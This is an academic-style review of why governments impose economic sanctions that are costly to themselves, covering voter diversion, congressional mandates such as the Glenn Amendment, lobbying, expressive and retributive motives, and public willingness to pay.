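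Liou tested this on 137 countries between 1975 and 2005, recording for each year whether a government had started a sanction, used military force or done neither. Years with both counted as military force, which made it harder to find support for a theory about sanctions. Governments were more likely to impose sanctions after a large nonviolent protest campaign, but only if opposition parties were strong in the legislature. The estimated effect became positive once the opposition held roughly a fifth of the seats, and it grew as the opposition's share rose. Violent unrest had no similar effect, and neither type of unrest made military force more likely.

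Liou argues that these governments have few other options. Attacking peaceful protesters tends to bring more people onto the streets, and a strong opposition can block reforms that might satisfy the protesters. Armed rebels get less sympathy, so a government can simply repress them.

This is suggestive, but some details do not fit a general theory of leaders courting voters. Sanctions were no more common before elections, when popularity should matter most. Slow growth and high inflation made no significant difference either. When there was no protest campaign, a stronger opposition was associated with fewer sanctions. Liou also does not test whether diversionary sanctions make governments more popular.

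Attia (2024), in *Divert When It Does Not Hurt*, found a closer link to the economy in the United States. Between 1989 and 2015, presidents used sanctions more when unemployment was high and their party was weak in Congress, but the sanctions they chose at those times did little harm to the American economy. A president facing high unemployment has good reason not to close export markets. In the American data, diversion therefore helps explain sanctions that do little economic harm at home, but does little to explain more harmful ones.

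### Why choose a sanction that hurts

Because Whang leaves out sender costs, even a small rise in approval is enough to make a sanction worthwhile. The result therefore cannot show that a leader would gain enough approval to justify a sanction that does serious damage at home.

The damage can be much greater when the target is a large economy. Farmer estimates that American sanctions on small developing countries cost about 5 cents of national income for every dollar of lost exports. Against a large industrial economy that retaliated, the loss would be 15 to 35 cents per dollar in the short term, and much more trade would be at stake. A leader who wanted only to be seen acting would avoid such a target or choose a measure with little economic effect. The Cato Institute recommends sanctions on symbolic targets, arguing that these would give politicians the same domestic benefits without harming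 innocent people abroad.

The best reply is that the public shares the cost of a sanction while the leader gets the credit, as Whang notes. If a sanction costs a country of 100 million people $10 billion, the average loss is $100 per person, and most people would not know that the sanction had caused it. In the earlier example, suppose the leader feels only 2 of the national cost of 10. The audience benefit needed to justify the sanction then falls from 9.5 to 1.5, so the leader can gain from a sanction that leaves the country worse off.

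This works while the losses are thinly spread and hard to trace, but not when they fall on a few industries, as with the grain embargo. Losses can also become large enough for everyone to notice. In Whang's first model, an extra percentage point of monthly inflation is associated with a 1.7-point fall in approval. At that rate, a sanction that raised consumer prices by 0.7 per cent in a month would cancel the 1.2-point gain. This is a rough guide, since voters may forgive price rises they blame on a foreign enemy. Ordinary American sanctions raise prices by far less, but an embargo on a major supplier of fuel could raise them that much.

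The reply also doesn't explain why a leader would pick an expensive sanction over a cheap one. If both earn the same approval, even a leader who feels only a fifth of the cost should prefer the cheap one. Voter approval can explain the choice only if voters give more credit for the expensive sanction. After an invasion by a major trading partner, for example, voters might see freezing a few officials' bank accounts as little better than doing nothing, and might accept only a measure that interrupts valuable trade. This is the most plausible way for voters to cause an expensive sanction, but it requires them to keep supporting it once they know what it costs them.

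## Legislatures and lobbies: sanctions the executive did not choose

A leader who cannot prevent a sanction may have to impose it even if it wins no approval from voters. The clearest examples come from the United States, where Congress can pass a law requiring the president to impose sanctions. The country then bears an economic loss that the executive may think pointless.

### How Congress forces a president's hand

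The process usually starts with a bill that is easy for legislators to support. In *How Congress Can Shape America's Use of Economic Sanctions*, the political scientist Jordan Tama (2025) points out that sanctions bills seldom require public spending and often attract support from both parties. They also let members of Congress show constituents that they are doing something about a foreign problem.

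*The Domestic and International Sources of Legislative Action on Economic Sanctions* (2026), by Tama and a colleague, covers American bills from 1987 to 2014. Members of Congress were more likely to propose sanctions on countries that violated international norms or threatened global security, but less likely to approve them if the target bought a lot of American exports. Members therefore seem to consider the cost to their own country, but mainly when they vote on a bill that might become law.

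The president can then veto the bill, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. In the earlier example, the sanction was worth −9.5 to the leader before any audience benefit. If Congress would override a veto, the president loses 9.5 either way, and a veto adds a public defeat, so signing is better even if the audience benefit is zero. Members can get a similar result by attaching the sanction to a law the president needs, such as the annual defence budget. A president who would lose 20 without that budget will accept it even with a sanction that loses them 9.5.

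Some laws contain an automatic trigger, which obliges the president to impose sanctions if a foreign government later does some specified thing. Legislators can vote for a trigger without expecting the sanctions to hurt anyone. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which banned most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified every year that the country had no nuclear bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*, few people thought the ban would ever take effect, and its main purpose was to warn Pakistan. But in 1990 President George H. W. Bush could not certify this, and the aid stopped.

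A trigger ties hands, in Fearon's sense, because it removes the hope that a friendly president will overlook the offence. It can also produce a sanction that nobody would have chosen at the time it takes effect. Congress accepts the risk of harm to the country when it makes the threat, and the harm follows if the threat fails, perhaps years later.

Many sanctions laws also give the president some discretion. A waiver lets the executive suspend a sanction the legislature has required, usually by declaring that this serves national security. An exemption removes particular goods or transactions from the sanction. The Arms Control Association observes that a waiver lets legislators look tough while the president takes responsibility for the sanction and any harm it does.

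Loose wording can also weaken a sanctions mandate. The Congressional Research Service (2026) examined a bill under which the president "shall" raise tariffs on Russian goods to a rate of "up to 500 percent". The bill set no minimum, so a very small increase might have been enough to comply. Officials also tend to read mandatory sanctions narrowly to keep some flexibility, as the Carnegie Endowment (2017) noted in an analysis of proposed sanctions on Iran.

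Tama reports that even when a sanctions law includes a waiver, the executive usually still imposes sanctions. Having to issue a waiver forces officials to make a decision and gives supporters of the sanction a chance to press their case. Tama's finding doesn't show how many of those sanctions the president would have imposed anyway, and some laws have had little effect. Tom Lantos, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that presidents had used waivers and other flexibility so freely that they had never sanctioned a foreign oil company for investing in Iran (quoted in The Forward's *Clash Brewing Over Iran*).

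### How often Congress prevails

In a study of presidential approval, Whang treats the president as the main decision-maker on American sanctions and gives several reasons for thinking Congress weak. The public holds presidents responsible for foreign policy. Congress has hundreds of members with different economic interests, so it rarely acts together, and most of its bills leave the president some discretion. Whang adds that members of Congress are more sensitive than presidents to the objections of particular interest groups, because a president depends on a broader electorate. If so, Congress should be less willing than the president to impose a sanction that badly hurts one industry.

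Tama (2020), in *Forcing the President's Hand*, reached a different conclusion, using a data set of over a hundred legislative sanctions proposals and a case study of two decades of bills aimed at Iran. Legislators overcame presidential opposition surprisingly often, and presidents signed and carried out sanctions laws they thought unwise. Tama also found that legislation could influence foreign governments and diplomacy in other ways.

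The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Whang asks who usually starts sanctions, while Tama asks what happens when Congress proposes one and the president objects. Congress could win many of these disputes and still be responsible for a small share of all sanctions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Congress interfering on Iran* quotes George Lopez, a sanctions scholar, as saying it was "pretty infrequent" for Congress to constrain or wreck a president's foreign policy initiative, but he was describing foreign policy as a whole. Sanctions may be an exception because they are one of the few foreign policy tools that Congress can use by passing a law.

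A sanction the president resisted can still be good policy. Tama credits Congress with leading the sanctions that brought Iran into nuclear talks under President Obama. The members who voted for those sanctions may have had an instrumental motive and simply disagreed with the president about what would work.

### Who gains and who pays

Legislators also respond to groups that want sanctions or fear them. Kaempfer and Lowenberg's *The Theory of International Economic Sanctions* (1988) analyzed sanctions using public choice, the branch of economics that treats government policy as the outcome of competing private interests. In *Sanctioning South Africa* (1989), they restated the theory and applied it to that country.

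They distinguish three reasons for supporting a sanction. People with a "noble" interest want the target to change its policy. Those with a "symbolic" interest get satisfaction from their country taking a stand, whether or not it has any effect. Those with a "base" interest gain financially, as steelmakers do when a sanction keeps out foreign steel. People who lose money from the sanction oppose it. Politicians tighten the sanction until the extra support they would get no longer exceeds the extra opposition.

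Organised groups have more influence than the size of their gains or losses would suggest. A few steel companies can easily lobby together, while millions of people who each pay slightly more for steel goods probably won't. This can produce a sanction that makes the country poorer, as an invented example shows. In it, each group's political pressure is its gain or loss multiplied by a weight for how well it lobbies.

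| Group | Gain or loss | Weight | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steelmakers | +3 in profit | 1.5 | +4.5 |
| Campaigners | +3 in moral satisfaction | 1 | +3 |
| Buyers of steel goods | −13 in higher costs | 0.5 | −6.5 |

The economy loses 10, because buyers lose 13 and steelmakers gain 3. But the supporters' combined pressure of 7.5 exceeds the buyers' 6.5, so the ban goes ahead. Neither group of supporters could have won alone. Kaempfer and Lowenberg think such alliances are usually necessary, because a sanction reduces total income and the losers would otherwise block it.

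They tested the theory on the sanctions that the main Western economies and Japan adopted against South Africa in 1986. If governments had wanted to do as much damage as possible, they would have restricted trade that South Africa could not easily replace. If home interests had mattered more, governments would have banned imports that competed with their own producers and avoided restricting their own exports.

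The evidence mostly fits the second prediction. At least one government restricted trade in each of nine product categories, and seven of these were imports, including steel, coal, textiles and farm goods. Only the United States and Canada banned South African coal, and both were coal exporters competing with South Africa. Before the bans, the United States bought 3.3 per cent of the coal that South Africa sold to the OECD, the group of mainly rich industrial countries, and Canada bought none. Western Europe and Japan, which bought about $1.2 billion of the $1.3 billion total, did not ban it.

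Some details do not fit the theory well. A ban on imported uranium raises costs for power companies, which are usually good at lobbying. Kaempfer and Lowenberg suggest that opponents of nuclear power may have wanted it. When the United States cancelled South Africa's sugar quota, it gave the quota to the Philippines, so American sugar growers gained nothing. Kaempfer and Lowenberg suspect another alliance, with supporters of the Philippine president. If such alliances can be assumed freely, the theory could explain almost any list of banned goods. Any government would also prefer measures that do it little harm, whatever its motive. The South African case is good evidence that governments were not trying to do maximum damage, but weaker evidence that lobbies decided which sanctions they imposed.

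McLean and Whang (2014) argue in *Designing foreign policy* that voters' wish for a response leads to some kind of sanction, but that leaders also consider the preferences of special interest groups when they design it. This makes an expensive sanction harder to explain by pressure from voters alone. Unless voters insist on a particular measure, exporters can usually steer the government towards one that does less harm to exports.

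Public choice theory can explain a sanction that is costly to the sender if the losses fall on people who are badly organised. It has more trouble explaining sanctions like the 1980 grain embargo, which hurt farmers. Tama's earlier research, summarised in a memo from the academic network PONARS Eurasia, found that corporate lobbying influenced congressional decisions on sanctions against China but not those against Iran or Russia. Lobbying mattered more when the two economies were closely connected, which is also when a sanction would do the most damage at home.

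### The nuclear tests of May 1998

American sanctions on India and Pakistan show how sanctions triggered by law can hurt a well-organised domestic group, and how long legislators will tolerate that harm.

On 11 and 13 May 1998, India tested five nuclear devices. The Glenn Amendment, which Congress first passed in 1977 and rewrote in 1994, required the president to impose sanctions "forthwith" on any country that exploded a nuclear device, unless it had done so before 1967. President Clinton imposed them on India on 13 May and on Pakistan on 30 May, after its own tests. The law ended most aid, all arms sales and most US government credit. It also barred American banks from most lending to the two governments and required American officials to oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank.

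The amendment required the president to impose sanctions and contained no waiver, but it let him delay them for up to 30 days by certifying that immediate sanctions would harm national security. Clinton chose not to delay, and so apparently gave up a fast way for Congress to grant him a waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*. By September his administration was asking Congress for more flexibility. One official, Stuart Eizenstat, told a Senate task force that it was "an absolute necessity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Seeks Flexibility in Imposing Sanctions*.

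American farmers noticed the first problem. They could still sell food to both countries, but the law had cut off the government credit guarantees that helped finance the sales. Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat and was about to take bids for 365,000 metric tons. Senator Mitch McConnell complained that stopping the sales would not change dinner in Islamabad, but "it sure will in Topeka". The Senate skipped its usual committee review and voted 98–0 to exempt farm credit for a year. Clinton signed the law on 14 July, one day before bidding closed, and American farmers won the contract.

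Hardly anyone mentioned nuclear weapons in the House debate, and the leading supporters of non-proliferation stayed away. Senator John Glenn, who had written the original amendment, threatened to filibuster the Senate bill and got a broader waiver removed from it. But the day after the House passed the farm exemption, while Glenn was training for a space shuttle flight, the Senate approved a waiver proposed by Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas. The waiver, which Congress attached to a large spending law in October, allowed the president to suspend most of the non-military sanctions for a year, and Clinton soon used it.

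In October 1999 Congress made the waiver permanent and extended it to the military sanctions, this time through the defence budget. The waiver also covered the older Pressler sanctions, which left Pakistan better placed under American nuclear law than before it tested a bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service, President George W. Bush removed the remaining test-related sanctions on 22 September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan after the 11 September attacks.

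Farmers and other businesses were only part of the reason for this retreat. Some senators feared that economic collapse in a nuclear-armed Pakistan would be worse than the tests. India had growing support in Congress, where its caucus had 115 members by mid-1999, and some members saw it as a counterweight to China. Still, the order of events fits the public-choice account well, because Congress removed the part that hurt farmers within about two months and took much longer over the rest.

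The whole policy was also less severe than it sounded. The Arms Control Association's figures imply that India's 1998 aid package shrank by only about $21 million, including $9 million in housing loan guarantees. Food aid worth about $92 million a year could continue. The Glenn Amendment is therefore a poor example of a country accepting a large loss for long, though it illustrates well how an old law can trigger sanctions automatically.

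### South Africa in 1986 and Russia in 2017

Two other American laws imposed sanctions the president did not choose, but without a trigger. In 1986 Congress enacted the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Ronald Reagan's veto, which is the clearest kind of evidence that he did not want the sanctions. The American measures that Kaempfer and Lowenberg examined date from the same episode, and many of them cost American producers little or even helped them. Congress could therefore overrule the president without imposing large costs on powerful domestic industries.

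President Trump had promised better relations with Russia, but in 2017 Congress passed a law that made many sanctions on Russia mandatory and gave itself a chance to block any attempt to lift them. The House approved the bill 419–3 and the Senate 98–2, and the Associated Press judged that these margins left Trump little choice but to sign. Party leaders had put sanctions on Iran and North Korea in the same bill, which made it harder to oppose.

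Voters had not demanded tougher sanctions on Russia. In a January 2017 poll cited in a PONARS Eurasia memo, the largest group in each party thought the existing sanctions were about right. According to the memo, members of Congress from both parties were partly defending their authority over foreign policy against a president they found unpredictable. That motive is separate from pleasing voters or lobbies. Paul Ryan, the Republican Speaker of the House, dismissed worries about American energy companies, but this was fairly easy because the United States traded little with Russia.

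Trump signed the law while calling it "significantly flawed". The White House then missed deadlines for several months, saying the law was already deterring Russia without new sanctions. The administration eventually imposed some sanctions. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, described even this modest compulsion as unusual.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, warned in 2017 that Congress imposes sanctions easily but is far slower to remove them, which gives the target less reason to change its behaviour. The sanctions on India and Pakistan seem to be an exception, perhaps because American farmers were losing an important customer in 1998. If no organised group at home is suffering from a sanction, few legislators have a reason to spend time ending it.

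### What foreign governments can infer

Observers can learn little about a president's resolve from a sanction that the president could not refuse. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the observer's belief that the sender was resolute stayed at 42 per cent if an irresolute sender would also have imposed the sanction, and a binding law ensures that an irresolute sender would. Even if the economic loss is large, it isn't a costly signal from the president, who did not choose it.

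A president's resistance to the law could lower the observer's estimate of the chance that he is resolute. Suppose an irresolute president would publicly oppose the law 80 per cent of the time and a resolute one only 20 per cent. After seeing opposition, the observer should lower that estimate from 42 per cent to 0.42 × 0.2 / (0.42 × 0.2 + 0.58 × 0.8), or about 15 per cent. This assumes that opposition reveals reluctance to punish the target, but presidents also oppose such laws to protect their own powers. Trump complained in 2017 that Congress was displacing "the President's exclusive constitutional authority". If both kinds of president would object equally often, the estimate stays at 42 per cent.

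Observers can learn more from a president's behaviour when the law allows a waiver, because a president who could waive a sanction but imposes it has made a choice. Fear of criticism from Congress may be part of the reason for that choice. Observers can also watch how fully the executive enforces the law.

However, a government considering breaking a rule may care less about the president's resolve than about whether punishment will follow. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that the effect of backing down in military disputes persisted after a change of leader, which suggests that reputations belong at least partly to countries. Congress could therefore give the United States a reputation for punishing violations even under a reluctant president. A trigger without a waiver should do this especially well, because it leaves the president almost nothing to decide.

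The threat would then depend on Congress leaving the law alone. Any government considering a nuclear test after 1998 could see that the Senate had voted unanimously within two months to relax the sanctions for the sake of a wheat sale. Peterson's finding that targets resist more after the United States backs down suggests that the vote may have weakened later threats. However, that study covered threats that Washington never carried out, not sanctions it quickly relaxed.

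India and Pakistan had already tested nuclear weapons despite the trigger, which made sanctions nearly certain. It may have deterred other governments, but those cases would not appear in the record of imposed sanctions because the law would never have been applied to them.

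## Expression and punishment: sanctions as moral condemnation

The explanations so far all depend on how others react: foreign governments revise their expectations, voters approve, or Congress threatens to override a veto. But a government might impose a sanction because it believes the target has done wrong and the wrong needs a response. It could think the sanction worthwhile even if the target never gives way and nobody else notices. The moral value of acting would then have to make up the missing 9.5 in the earlier example.

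Scholars often call such sanctions expressive, but the word covers three different ideas. Two come from Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist who helped found peace research. In a 1959 article on pacifism, he called behaviour expressive if it releases the tension that a conflict builds up. In *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967), he used the word for a "clear signal to everyone" that the sender disapproves of what the target has done. In *International Sanctions as International Punishment* (1989), the political scientist Kim Richard Nossal noticed the change of definition and argued for a third idea, retribution.

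Two hypothetical sanctions show how these ideas differ. In the first, a government makes the target's banks lose money, and no outsider ever finds out who did it. In the second, it publicly bans the target's leaders from holding bank accounts they never had.

| Idea | What counts as success | Secret sanction that hurts | Public sanction that does not hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of tension | The sender's anger subsides | Possibly, for the few who know | Possibly |
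| Signal of disapproval | Others learn that the sender disapproves | Fails | Succeeds |
| Retribution | The target suffers for what it did | Succeeds | Fails |

Unlike retribution, a signal of disapproval requires an audience. A government with a purely expressive motive would send the signal even if it expected to influence nobody.

Real sanctions usually mix these motives. According to Econlib, an economics reference site, Western governments designed their sanctions on South Africa and Burma mainly to satisfy people at home, make moral and historical statements, and warn future offenders. A public announcement serves all three purposes, so we can't tell from it which one mattered most. A leader who imposes sanctions to win votes from people who want a wrong condemned is seeking an audience benefit, even though the voters' motive is expressive.

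### Rhodesia after 1965

On 11 November 1965, Ian Smith's white-minority government declared Rhodesia independent of Britain. Britain, which had already ruled out using force, imposed sanctions. The UN Security Council called on all countries not to recognise the new government or have any relations with it.

Two months later, Galtung interviewed Rhodesians, mostly businessmen, and doubted that the sanctions would make Smith give way. The usual theory was that economic damage would split the country's leaders, or turn the people against them, until the government yielded. Galtung called this naive because hardship can unite people first. Shops in Salisbury, the capital, displayed posters of determined Rhodesians in uniform tightening their belts.

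Galtung argued that a government may impose such sanctions anyway because it can't use force and doing nothing would look like complicity. A sanction at least makes its disapproval clear. This resembles Baldwin's logic of choice, but it leaves open who would see the complicity. The government may fear blame from others, or it may believe that trading with Smith would make it a partner in the wrong, which would be a reason to stop even if nobody were watching.

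Hoffmann (1967), in *The Functions of Economic Sanctions*, asked why governments choose sanctions over other responses between passivity and war, and compared Britain's decision to sanction Rhodesia with the League of Nations' sanctions on Italy in 1935. Hoffmann argued that the League's members acted on mistaken legalistic theories of international politics, while Britain was looking for an "escape" from political cross-pressure. African governments wanted Britain to end the white settlers' rebellion. Many people in Britain had friends or relatives among the settlers and would not have accepted a war against them, so sanctions gave each side part of what it wanted.

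On this account, the sanctions against Rhodesia are a poor example of a government acting from moral conviction. Such conviction may still have mattered indirectly, because some of the pressure on the government came from people who thought white-minority rule was wrong.

Gerald Schneider's 2026 review essay reassesses Galtung's article, mainly its pessimism about coercion. Schneider compared the effectiveness of sanctions between 1949 and 2023 and concluded that their limited success during the Cold War may partly explain Galtung's doubts. His discussion of recent research supports Galtung's view that sanctions by international organisations work better than those by single countries. The essay is part of a special issue on Galtung's work. In *Introduction*, Schneider and Gleditsch (2026) recall that peace researchers received the sanctions article with enthusiasm. Galtung thought sanctions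 could still serve as moral expression when they failed to coerce. If his pessimism partly reflected the period, fewer sanctions today need to be explained as expression, but those with little chance of working still do.

### Nossal's argument that punishment always works

Nossal goes further than Galtung by treating punishment as a purpose in its own right. The argument has four premises:

1. Governments impose sanctions in response to what they see as moral wrongdoing, and intend them as punishment.
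2. Punishment can have three purposes: to compel the offender to stop, to deter future offences, or to repay the offence.
3. Repayment concerns only the past, so it succeeds as soon as the offender suffers harm.
4. Sanctions always do the target some harm.

Retributive sanctions therefore always "work". Nossal thinks this may explain why governments keep using a tool that rarely changes the target's behaviour.

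The first premise is partly a definition. Nossal reserves the word "sanction" for measures that answer a wrong, citing the Latin *sanctio*, a penalty for breaking a law and especially for violating something sacred. An export ban that keeps weapons technology from a rival would not qualify unless the sender thought the rival had done something immoral. This usage is reasonable, but it can't show that governments usually restrict trade for moral reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* gives a weaker reading, in which the target need only have displeased the sender, as an informer displeases a mafia boss. Nossal's definition requires the sender to see the act as morally wrong.

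Nossal admits that what a government sees as wrong also depends on who did it. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Many Western leaders called it murder, and sanctions followed. In July 1988 an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290. Western governments generally called that a tragic accident, and Iran's demand for sanctions on the United States got no international support. The cases differed in other ways besides the nationality of the crews, but the contrast suggests that moral outrage alone doesn't determine whom governments punish. Sanctions can still be punishment when governments are biased about whom they punish, so this doesn't refute the premise, but something else has to explain which offenders escape.

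Supporters of sanctions don't always want to punish. In 1938 a study group at Britain's Royal Institute of International Affairs held that the League of Nations' rules were meant only to stop aggression from succeeding. Nossal replies that the League, like a domestic legal system, had rules, penalties and a body to apply them. But this similarity doesn't show what League members wanted, so Nossal's conclusion that a desire to punish is always a factor seems too strong.

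The second premise lists the possible purposes fairly, but it is hard to tell which one a government had. Nossal tries to identify the purpose of the American measures, including the 1980 grain embargo, that followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American officials hardly expected the Soviet Union to withdraw, which counts against compulsion. President Carter's speeches give more support to deterrence, but within weeks he was relying on a threat of force to prevent further Soviet expansion. That leaves retribution, and Carter later wrote that he was "determined to make them pay for their unwarranted aggression".

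This is suggestive, but a government that wants to deter future invasions would also talk about making the invader pay. The Korean airliner is a better example. Nossal notes that such an incident was very unlikely to happen again, so there was little to deter, yet Western governments still wanted to penalise the Soviet Union. Even in this case, they may have wanted to look firm to their voters.

Leaders' statements can understate or overstate how much retribution motivates them. Nossal thinks leaders hide their anger because they need to appear rational. Margaret Doxey, a sanctions scholar, observed that policymakers often protect themselves from accusations of failure by saying punishment was the aim all along. Talk of punishment is therefore more convincing when a leader announces a sanction than after it has failed. Some of Nossal's evidence is early enough to be convincing, since Carter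 promised "severe political consequences" on 31 December 1979, within days of the invasion.

The third premise makes success sound easier than it is. Nossal says retribution is effective to the extent that it harms the offender, so it can succeed a little or a lot. Suppose a government thinks an invasion deserves 100 units of harm and its sanctions inflict 5. It has achieved 5 per cent of what it wanted and might well be disappointed. The harm also has to reach those responsible, but an embargo on a dictatorship may fall mostly on people who had no say in its policies.

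Senders treat economic harm as an achievement. Hofer and Kanfash point out in *Sanctions as Violence* that the governments sanctioning Russia proudly say their measures will "cripple" its economy. This fits retribution, but it also fits denial, since a country with a weaker economy can afford fewer weapons.

Even if all four premises were true, they would explain why a government might not mind that a sanction fails to change the target's conduct, but not why repaying the wrong is worth a large loss at home.

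### Baldwin's objection

Baldwin thinks that scholars who call a sanction expressive stop looking for its purpose too early. He calls an action instrumental if someone does it for the results they expect, and expressive if they do it for its own sake. One scholar had suggested that American sanctions on Cuba became mainly a punishment once they had failed to overthrow Fidel Castro. Baldwin wrote that "pure, unadulterated sadism" is rarely a goal of foreign policy, and he found three practical purposes for the sanctions: making Cuba a less attractive example to other countries, limiting what Castro could do, and imposing costs on the Soviet Union, which supported him.

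Nossal agrees, but denies that retribution is sadism. A sadist enjoys causing pain whether or not the victim has done anything wrong, while a punisher acts because of a wrong. A librarian who keeps fining a borrower for an overdue book is not a sadist, even if the borrower will never return it. Nossal also denies that punishment merely vents emotion, and calls it instrumental because it aims to make the offender suffer what the offence deserves. The two scholars therefore agree that sanctions have a purpose, but disagree about whether that purpose has to lie in the future.

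Nossal's more important reply is that analysts try to make decisions look purposeful, and a clever one can find a sensible aim for almost any policy, even an aim its makers never had. The three purposes Baldwin lists for the embargo on Cuba are good reasons for it, and they show that a rational government could have imposed it. But it would take evidence from the time to show that the American government did so for those reasons.

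The same problem affects Nossal's theory, because an analyst who looks for a desire to punish can find one after almost any offence. Nossal concedes that it is hard to know what leaders are thinking, and calls the argument suggestive. Baldwin's advice to look for practical purposes first is still sensible, as long as analysts don't assume that a possible purpose was the real one.

### Sanctions that do the target no harm

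Nossal's fourth premise, that sanctions always hurt the target, has at least one clear exception. Between July 2020 and March 2021, China imposed sanctions on Western politicians who had criticised its human rights record. One of them, Senator Ted Cruz, kept all his assets in the United States and had no plans to visit China, so the sanctions did him no material harm. If they were meant as retribution, they failed unless the public condemnation itself hurt him. Cruz still responded angrily, calling China the "single greatest geopolitical threat" to the United States.

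Love (2025), in *Why Being Sanctioned Changes How You Think*, an Oxford master's thesis, tries to explain such reactions. Love argues that sanctions tell the target that the sender regards it as an enemy, and expresses the strength of this message as

E = βH + I

- E is the total enmity that the sanction communicates.
- H is the economic harm it does, and β is how much enmity each unit of harm adds.
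- I is the enmity that comes from showing an intention to do harm.

If the sanction does no harm, H is zero, but the target still receives I.

To test this, Love collected 105 tweets about China that nine sanctioned American and British lawmakers posted within five days before or after the announcement. A language model scored each tweet for 28 emotions. Love then used a regression discontinuity design, which fits separate trends to the scores before and after the announcement and measures the jump between them. Anger, annoyance and disapproval rose, while joy and some other positive emotions fell. Scores from two other language models also showed a rise in negative emotion, but neither set confirmed a general fall in positive emotion.

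Nine people are a very small sample. They also tweeted about China much more after the announcement, so the later tweets may differ in other ways from the earlier ones. The rise in disapproval shrank when Love left out the first days after the announcement, which suggests it faded quickly. Members of Congress whom China had not sanctioned also expressed more sadness and disappointment in tweets about China. Love attributes this to loyalty to their colleagues, but both groups may have been reacting to the same news. Politicians also have an incentive to look angry at an unpopular foreign government.

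The thesis is therefore modest evidence that a sanction can anger its target without costing it anything. Love's theory also predicts that this hostility makes the target less willing to cooperate, but angry tweets don't show that it does.

Galtung saw something similar in the UN sanctions on Yugoslavia in 1993, where the harm was severe. He observed that the sanctions had united the population. Even the democratic opposition, which strongly disagreed with Slobodan Milošević's government over its use of violence, thought them unjust. A government that only wants to condemn a wrong can accept this reaction, but the condemnation may hinder a government that also wants the target to change course.

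### Whether self-harm strengthens condemnation

None of this explains why a government would condemn a wrong in a way that hurts its own country. The loss may make the condemnation stronger. Baldwin and Doxey both think it does, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but this is the costly-signal argument again, which works only if there is an audience for the signal.

If a government has no audience in mind, its choice of sanction depends on how much it values the sacrifice itself. Suppose that condemning a wrong is worth 6 to the government, and that each unit of cost it bears adds a moral value of s. A sanction that costs it c then has a net value of 6 + sc − c. The government can choose between a travel ban that costs 1 and a trade embargo that costs 10.

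| Moral value of each unit of loss (s) | Travel ban | Trade embargo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 8 |

If s is zero, the cost only limits how much condemnation the government will express. If s is 0.5, the sacrifice makes the embargo better than doing nothing, but the government still prefers the travel ban. It chooses the embargo only if s is more than 1, meaning that the government values giving something up more than keeping it.

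That sounds strange for most losses, but complicity makes sense of it. A government that thinks trade with the target is tainted wants to give up the profits. The country that trades most with the wrongdoer is the most involved, so it has the most to give up. This is probably the best argument that the expressive motive explains high sender costs, because it explains why a cheap sanction would not be enough.

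Retribution has no such link to sacrifice. A government that wants the target to suffer should look for measures that do the target the most damage for the least loss at home. A boycott of tobacco, Rhodesia's main export, fitted this aim because it was expected to hurt Rhodesia more than Britain. Retribution can explain a sanction that causes large losses at home only if sanctions with smaller losses would not hurt the target enough.

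The complicity argument implies that the biggest trading partners should have made the biggest sacrifices, and Rhodesia offers a rough test of this. Galtung compared the measures that sixty countries had reported to the UN by March 1966 and found instead that the less a country traded with Rhodesia, the more complete its boycott tended to be. He warned that the figures came from a press release and needed great caution.

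Some big traders may have cared less about white-minority rule, and South Africa and Portugal openly sympathised with Smith. Rhodesia's African neighbours are more informative. Estimates from early 1966 put Zambia's export sanctions at 30 per cent effective and Malawi's at zero. Galtung thought these countries, along with the Congo, worried more about their own vulnerable economies than about sanctioning an ideological enemy.

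Norway had much less at stake, but it also partly protected its own traders by exempting contracts made before 27 November 1965. Its trade with Rhodesia rose at first and did not decline steadily until the summer of 1966. Galtung compared this to rewarding a child for misbehaving at breakfast and punishing it in the afternoon. Cost seems to have limited condemnation more than it strengthened it, and surveys likewise find that moral arguments for sanctions become less persuasive as the cost rises.

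Not imposing sanctions may also be the more moral choice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who have written about the ethics of sanctions judge them by the rules for a just war. Under those rules, punishment is not a just cause, and sending a message does not seem to be one either. The good that a sanction does in ending the wrong must also outweigh all the harm it causes, including harm to the sender's own citizens. A harmful sanction with no real chance of changing the target's conduct fails that test, even if the condemnation is sincere.

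## Whether public support survives the cost

The voter and expressive explanations both depend on citizens accepting losses. A leader cannot win approval with an expensive sanction if voters turn against it when they learn the price, and a government acting on its people's moral anger has less reason to continue if the anger fades. Researchers therefore try to measure willingness to pay, the personal or national loss citizens say they would accept for a sanction.

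Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 prompted many polls on whether people would still support sanctions that cost them money. In Morning Consult's *Americans Support Sanctions Against Russia* (2022), 46 per cent of American voters supported sanctions even if prices at home rose, 30 per cent supported them only if prices did not rise, and 7 per cent opposed them either way. About three-quarters therefore supported sanctions that did not raise prices, but two-fifths of that group did not support them if prices rose. Bialik and Orth's *Half of Americans support sanctioning Russia* (2022) reported similar support, even with big price increases, from a poll that ended two days before the invasion.

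American support for putting sanctions on Russia ahead of the economy fell between March and May 2022. Dick, in *Americans are Increasingly Wary of US Efforts to Harm Russia*, cites a monthly poll in which people had to choose between the two. In March, 55 per cent wanted sanctions to be as effective as possible even if they damaged the American economy. By May only 45 per cent did, and 51 per cent preferred to limit the damage even if that weakened the sanctions. Dick writes for the Ron Paul Institute, which opposes American intervention abroad, but the Associated Press reported the same poll. People who preferred to limit the damage may still have wanted milder sanctions. In a Monmouth University poll that May, 77 per cent of Americans supported sanctions on Russia, and in 2026 the IAI, an Italian foreign policy institute, still saw general public support for them on both sides of the Atlantic.

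Polls like these probably overstate how much people would give up. E-International Relations, an academic website, points out that most of them ask about sanctions first and mention the cost only afterwards, when people may not want to take back an answer they have just given. Respondents could also take "higher prices" to mean anything from a few cents to a few thousand dollars. Experiments can avoid both problems by stating the cost from the start and varying it.

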